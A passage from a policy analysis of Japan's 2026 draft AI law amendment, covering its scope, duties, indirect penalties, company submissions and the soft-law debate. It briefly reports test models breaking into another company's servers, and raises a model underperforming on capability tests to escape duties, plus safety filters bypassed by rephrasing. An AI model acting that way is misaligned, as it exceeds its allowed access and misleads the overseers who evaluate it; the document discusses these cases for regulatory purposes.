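- **11 November:** Officials presented a first draft with four elements: a duty to take safety measures, reports to the state, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. Six companies gave evidence. Kyodo News, as relayed by the Chinese site IT Home, reported that the government wanted to be able to act against companies that refused to discuss a problem.
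- **18 November:** The group circulated an outline among its members instead of meeting. It separated reports of serious harm from reports the state demands, and added a larger role for Japan's AISI.
- **27 November:** The government outlined the bill itself, which it wants to finish early and send to parliament, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

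Preparation began well before October. According to a Cabinet Office paper, a group on institutional reform met four times in February and March 2026, and another group met three times in those months to discuss strengthening Japan's AISI. In June, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council recommended replacing detailed specifications with rules about performance and results. They also recommended creating or tightening rules where the risk required it, and enforcing them better. They treated binding law and goals as compatible months before the working group did.

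The group worked quickly and left little time for consultation. Its outline came only a week after the companies gave evidence, and the Cabinet Office kept two of their six submissions confidential. The Japan Association of New Economy had complained in June about having less than a week to comment on a non-binding plan. A short consultation is harder to justify for a bill that could lead to prison sentences.

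### Which models and risks the bill would cover

Officials divided AI systems by capability and by type of risk, and found a strong need for new binding law in only one of the four combinations.

| | Specified extreme risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI | New binding duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

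The extreme risks are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons (CBRNE), and unexpected model behaviour that causes serious disorder. The working group rejected a general law on all the risks of AI. It also wrote that regulating the development or use of AI as such was inappropriate, and that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting both. The plan to review more than 16,000 laws and rules to accommodate AI, which Ziegler reported on 5 December, fits that policy.

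The duties would fall on companies that provide AI as a service. People who use AI would face no new penalties, because criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what they might do wrong. A company that builds another firm's model into its own product would generally not have the same duties as the model's supplier. The working group reasoned that the supplier is better placed to make the model safe, though the product's builder may give the model tools or access that the supplier never tested.

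Foreign services would be covered if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. This helps foreign companies know that the law applies to them. But the number of Japanese users is a poor measure of danger, since a terrorist group needs only one account. A very capable model with few users in Japan could fall outside the law.

### Duties and powers

The November outline listed five matters for the law to cover:

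1. **Safety measures.** A covered provider must take steps to protect people from the specified risks.
2. **Reports.** It must tell the state when serious harm occurs, and answer when the state demands information.
3. **Recommendations and orders.** The state can recommend better safety measures and then order them.
4. **Penalties.** These apply to breaches of the reporting duty or of an order.
5. **Japan's AISI.** The institute, which already evaluates models, gets a larger role.

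According to the clearest account, from Kyodo News as relayed by IT Home, the first duty would require providers to make their AI refuse questions that could help terrorists, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Providers would also have to prevent their AI from unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers, as OpenAI's test models did in July.

These duties are goals, since the provider can choose how to train the model, isolate it from other networks or filter requests. The bill would therefore make Japan's approach binding for a few dangerous models while keeping regulation goal-based. It might also include more specific duties. Faisal (2026) reports in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* that providers of models with offensive hacking abilities would have user-verification duties.

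Someone still has to judge whether a company has met a binding goal. A model that refused every question about viruses would be useless to doctors, while one that refused only questions containing the word "bioweapon" would be easy to get around. Faisal reports that Japan's AISI would assess a model's performance and decide whether its safeguards were good enough. The outline did not settle the extent of the institute's role.

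### Penalties for ignoring the state

The working group called its penalties "indirect". A company that released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would break its duty but would not face punishment for that alone. Officials would first recommend changes and then issue an order. They could punish the company only if it disobeyed the order.

The November outline was inconsistent about what would trigger penalties. One passage applied them to breaking an order, another to ignoring a recommendation. Later reports by Jiji and Kyodo both describe penalties for disobeying orders, so ignoring a recommendation would carry no penalty by itself.

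There are two good arguments for this design. A company would know exactly what it had to change before it risked punishment, so it would have less reason to hold back harmless products. Officials would also have an easier case to prove. After the 2008 crisis, Britain's FSA could not punish RBS's leaders because it would have had to show that their judgement was clearly unreasonable. A Japanese official would only have to show that the company had received a valid order and disobeyed it, although the company could still challenge the order.

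But a careless developer could release a model with weak safeguards, wait for officials to notice and then comply without penalty. That is tolerable when the harm is a stolen password, but much worse when it is an epidemic. At the first meeting, members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. The November outline rejected direct penalties, and its five items did not include a separate emergency power.

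Faisal reports fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. Officials could inspect companies with inadequate safety measures, punish false reports and publish the names of firms that ignored recommendations or orders. The November outline set no amounts, and neither Jiji nor Kyodo reported any, so these figures are less certain than the duties.

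If the figure is right, the fine is too small by itself to influence a large developer. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $628,000 in under seven minutes. The maximum fines in California and the EU are higher. A prison term might worry an executive in Tokyo, but most executives of the leading developers live abroad. Bad publicity, or losing Japanese customers who do not want a supplier that defies the government, could cost a company more than the fine.

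### A dangerous release under the old law and the draft

Suppose a foreign developer finds in testing that its new model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. It releases the model anyway, through an app popular in Japan, with a filter that users can bypass by rephrasing their questions. A researcher in Osaka notices and warns the government.

| Step | AI Promotion Act as passed | Draft amendment |
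|---|---|---|
| The developer finds the danger before release | It need not tell anyone | The outline lists no duty to notify the state before release |
| It releases the model with a weak filter | It breaks no duty that carries a penalty | It breaks the duty to take safety measures, but faces no penalty yet |
| Officials ask for its test results | It can refuse | It must answer. Refusing is punishable |
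| Officials find the filter inadequate | They can offer guidance or advice | They recommend a better filter, then order it |
| The developer still refuses | Officials have no further power over it under the Act | They can seek a penalty |
| Someone uses the model in an attack | Criminal law applies to the attacker | Criminal law still applies to the attacker, and the developer must report the harm |

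The draft matters most once officials start asking questions. It gives them no warning before release, and in this example they depend on a researcher in Osaka to alert them.

Each step also takes time. If officials needed 30 days each to obtain the test results, judge them, see whether the developer followed a recommendation and issue an order, the weak filter would stay in place for 120 days. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that models can complete nearly doubles in that time. A cooperative developer would repair the filter after the first phone call, as it might have done under Article 16. So the draft matters most for uncooperative developers, but it is also slowest with them.

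An order might not be able to stop the release either. The outline describes orders about safety measures. If these could include suspending the model in Japan, officials could step in when other measures failed, but suspension would not stop people from using copies of a model whose weights the developer had published.

### What the government has not decided

The most important open question is which models count as highly capable. Officials compared the compute thresholds in the EU and US states, but the November outline set no number. At the first meeting, someone pointed out that the computing power needed for a given capability would keep falling, so the law would also need measures of capability. Measuring capability would cover small but dangerous models. But it would leave companies less sure whether the law applied to them, and a model that scored below its true ability on a test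 might escape the duties.

Japanese statutes often leave details such as the threshold to a cabinet order, which ministers can change without a vote in parliament. That would let officials update the threshold every few months, whereas changing a number in the statute itself would require another amendment.

The government has also not decided how the law will treat research, development and providing a service. If duties start only when a company offers a model to the public, they may not cover a model in internal testing, even one that breaks into another company's servers. The draft would then forbid accidents like the one in July but not clearly cover the models that caused it.

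The automatic reporting duty covers serious harm that has already occurred. The working group wrote that officials must also be able to gather information when serious harm is likely, but to do that they need to know what to ask about. Unless the bill defines harm broadly, a developer could leave a near miss unreported, as it can under California's SB 53.

### What the companies asked for

Six companies gave evidence on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office kept the submissions of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan confidential. 日本時事新聞 describes three of the others.

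Anthropic Japan supported binding law because it thought voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It asked for clear rules and government oversight limited to developers of the most advanced models. The rules could require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in every country, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards any legal duty.

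This is a notable position for a company the bill would bind, but Anthropic would lose little from it. It already has to report incidents in California and the EU, and it promised regular risk reports when it dropped its pledge to pause. Duties like these would be a greater burden on rivals that do less. The proposal still has merit because officials would learn about risks from a half-yearly report before harm occurred, which the outline's five items do not clearly ensure.

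Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government to avoid imposing duties before a company offers a model. If Japan required incident reports, it said, they should fit the existing system for cyber incidents and cover cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every company, whatever its size or home country, and whether or not it published its models' weights.

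Its last request would close some gaps, because small developers and those that publish weights can also release dangerous models. Avoiding duplicate reports is also sensible. But if reports were limited to actual damage in Japan, officials there would have to learn of foreign near misses from the news. The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, would probably not have required a report.

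SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, asked the government to demand only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It also argued that the law must be as effective for services based abroad as for those in Japan, or companies in Japan would bear most of the burden. The concern is reasonable, since Japanese authorities can inspect an office in Tokyo much more easily than one in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

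The outline of 18 November included several of these requests: consistency with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets, fewer duplicate reports and coverage of foreign services. This overlap does not show that the companies wrote the policy. Members had already raised the problem of foreign enforcement on 28 October, two weeks before the hearing, and the outline did not adopt Anthropic's proposal for half-yearly reports.

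### A separate panel on liability

On 24 November another panel began to consider who should pay when AI causes damage. Shishido also chairs this panel, which has 12 experts. It aims to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press in *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026).

The panel is preparing for the spread of AI agents. If an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking, current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. Shiozaki said he wanted to avoid "a vacuum of responsibility".

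The new panel could bring back some of the strict liability that METI proposed but Japan's AI policy left out. Liability law suits losses like an unwanted hotel bill, because somebody can measure them and pay for them. The panel's work may therefore make agile governance more effective for everyday harms, but it will not replace safety duties for harms too large for any developer to pay for.

### Did soft law fail?

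The argument that soft law failed is that some companies did not cooperate when the state asked them for information, and the working group then concluded that binding powers to gather it were necessary. Habuka had argued that companies would share more if they did not fear punishment. Japan offered them that arrangement for over a year, but some still did not cooperate.

The government kept soft law for three of the four combinations of capability and risk, which critics who take this view have to explain. If guidelines had failed in general, one would expect a broader bill. The critics also lack figures on the share of requests refused. Two refusals out of four requests would be a serious failure, while two out of 200 might not be. If the refusals concerned images or copyright, they would be weak evidence of how frontier developers respond to questions about weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI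 joined the finance ministry's task force in May without any legal duty to do so.

Even so, one company's refusal can defeat a scheme to detect dangerous models, whereas a guideline on fair hiring can do some good if 95% of companies follow it. The working group therefore did not need to show that most companies were uncooperative to justify a power to compel answers.

### Or did agile governance work?

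Supporters can point out that Japan never presented the 2025 Act as final. The interim report by the advisory bodies AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 had recommended studying the legal framework further once the first measures were in place, so that Japan could respond to future risks. Parliament then included a review clause in the Act. The government outlined binding duties on 27 November 2026, just under 15 months after the Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026) reports that the ruling party had already endorsed a version of agile governance that combined soft and binding law in May. The same law professor helped to lead both METI's study group and the 2026 working group, which also suggests continuity rather than a change of mind.

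The absence of a catastrophe is good evidence for this view. Britain reformed its financial supervision after its banks had collapsed, and Japan passed its law on sarin after the second attack. This time the Japanese government acted on warnings. Waiting also had some benefits, since lawmakers in 2024 would probably not have thought to require companies to stop their own AI from hacking strangers.

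But supporters have to show that the review clause caused the correction. The clause set no deadline and gave nobody new information, and Parliament can amend any law without one. Much of the pressure came from abroad. Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack, and California and the EU already had binding duties that Japan could copy. The clause and the annual plans probably made the change quicker and less embarrassing, but nobody can tell by how much.

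They must also allow for luck, because 15 months without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of whether it was wise to go without binding powers.

The correction is not finished, and Faisal expects the bill to go to the parliamentary session that opens in early 2027. If it followed the same timetable as the original Act, the new duties would take full effect in September 2027, over 15 months after the ruling party asked the government to consider penalties in May 2026. The second Basic Plan, which needed no vote in parliament, came only about three months after the announcement of Mythos.

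If supporters count every revision as a success, agile governance becomes impossible to refute, because even abandoning it would count in its favor. It is fairer to judge its features separately. Frequent revision did reasonably well, since officials noticed a weakness and drafted a remedy before a disaster. Purely voluntary information gathering did badly enough that the people using it wanted to replace it. The bill provides little evidence about goals, because it would keep them and no regulator in Japan has yet tried to enforce one against a frontier developer.

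The government could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how many companies it questioned under Article 16, what it asked, how many answered and how long they took. It could leave out the companies' names and trade secrets. The new powers would be a precaution against a rare refusal if nearly all frontier developers had answered promptly. But if several had ignored questions about dangerous capabilities, the government would have spent more than a year with less information about those models than it had assumed in its policy.
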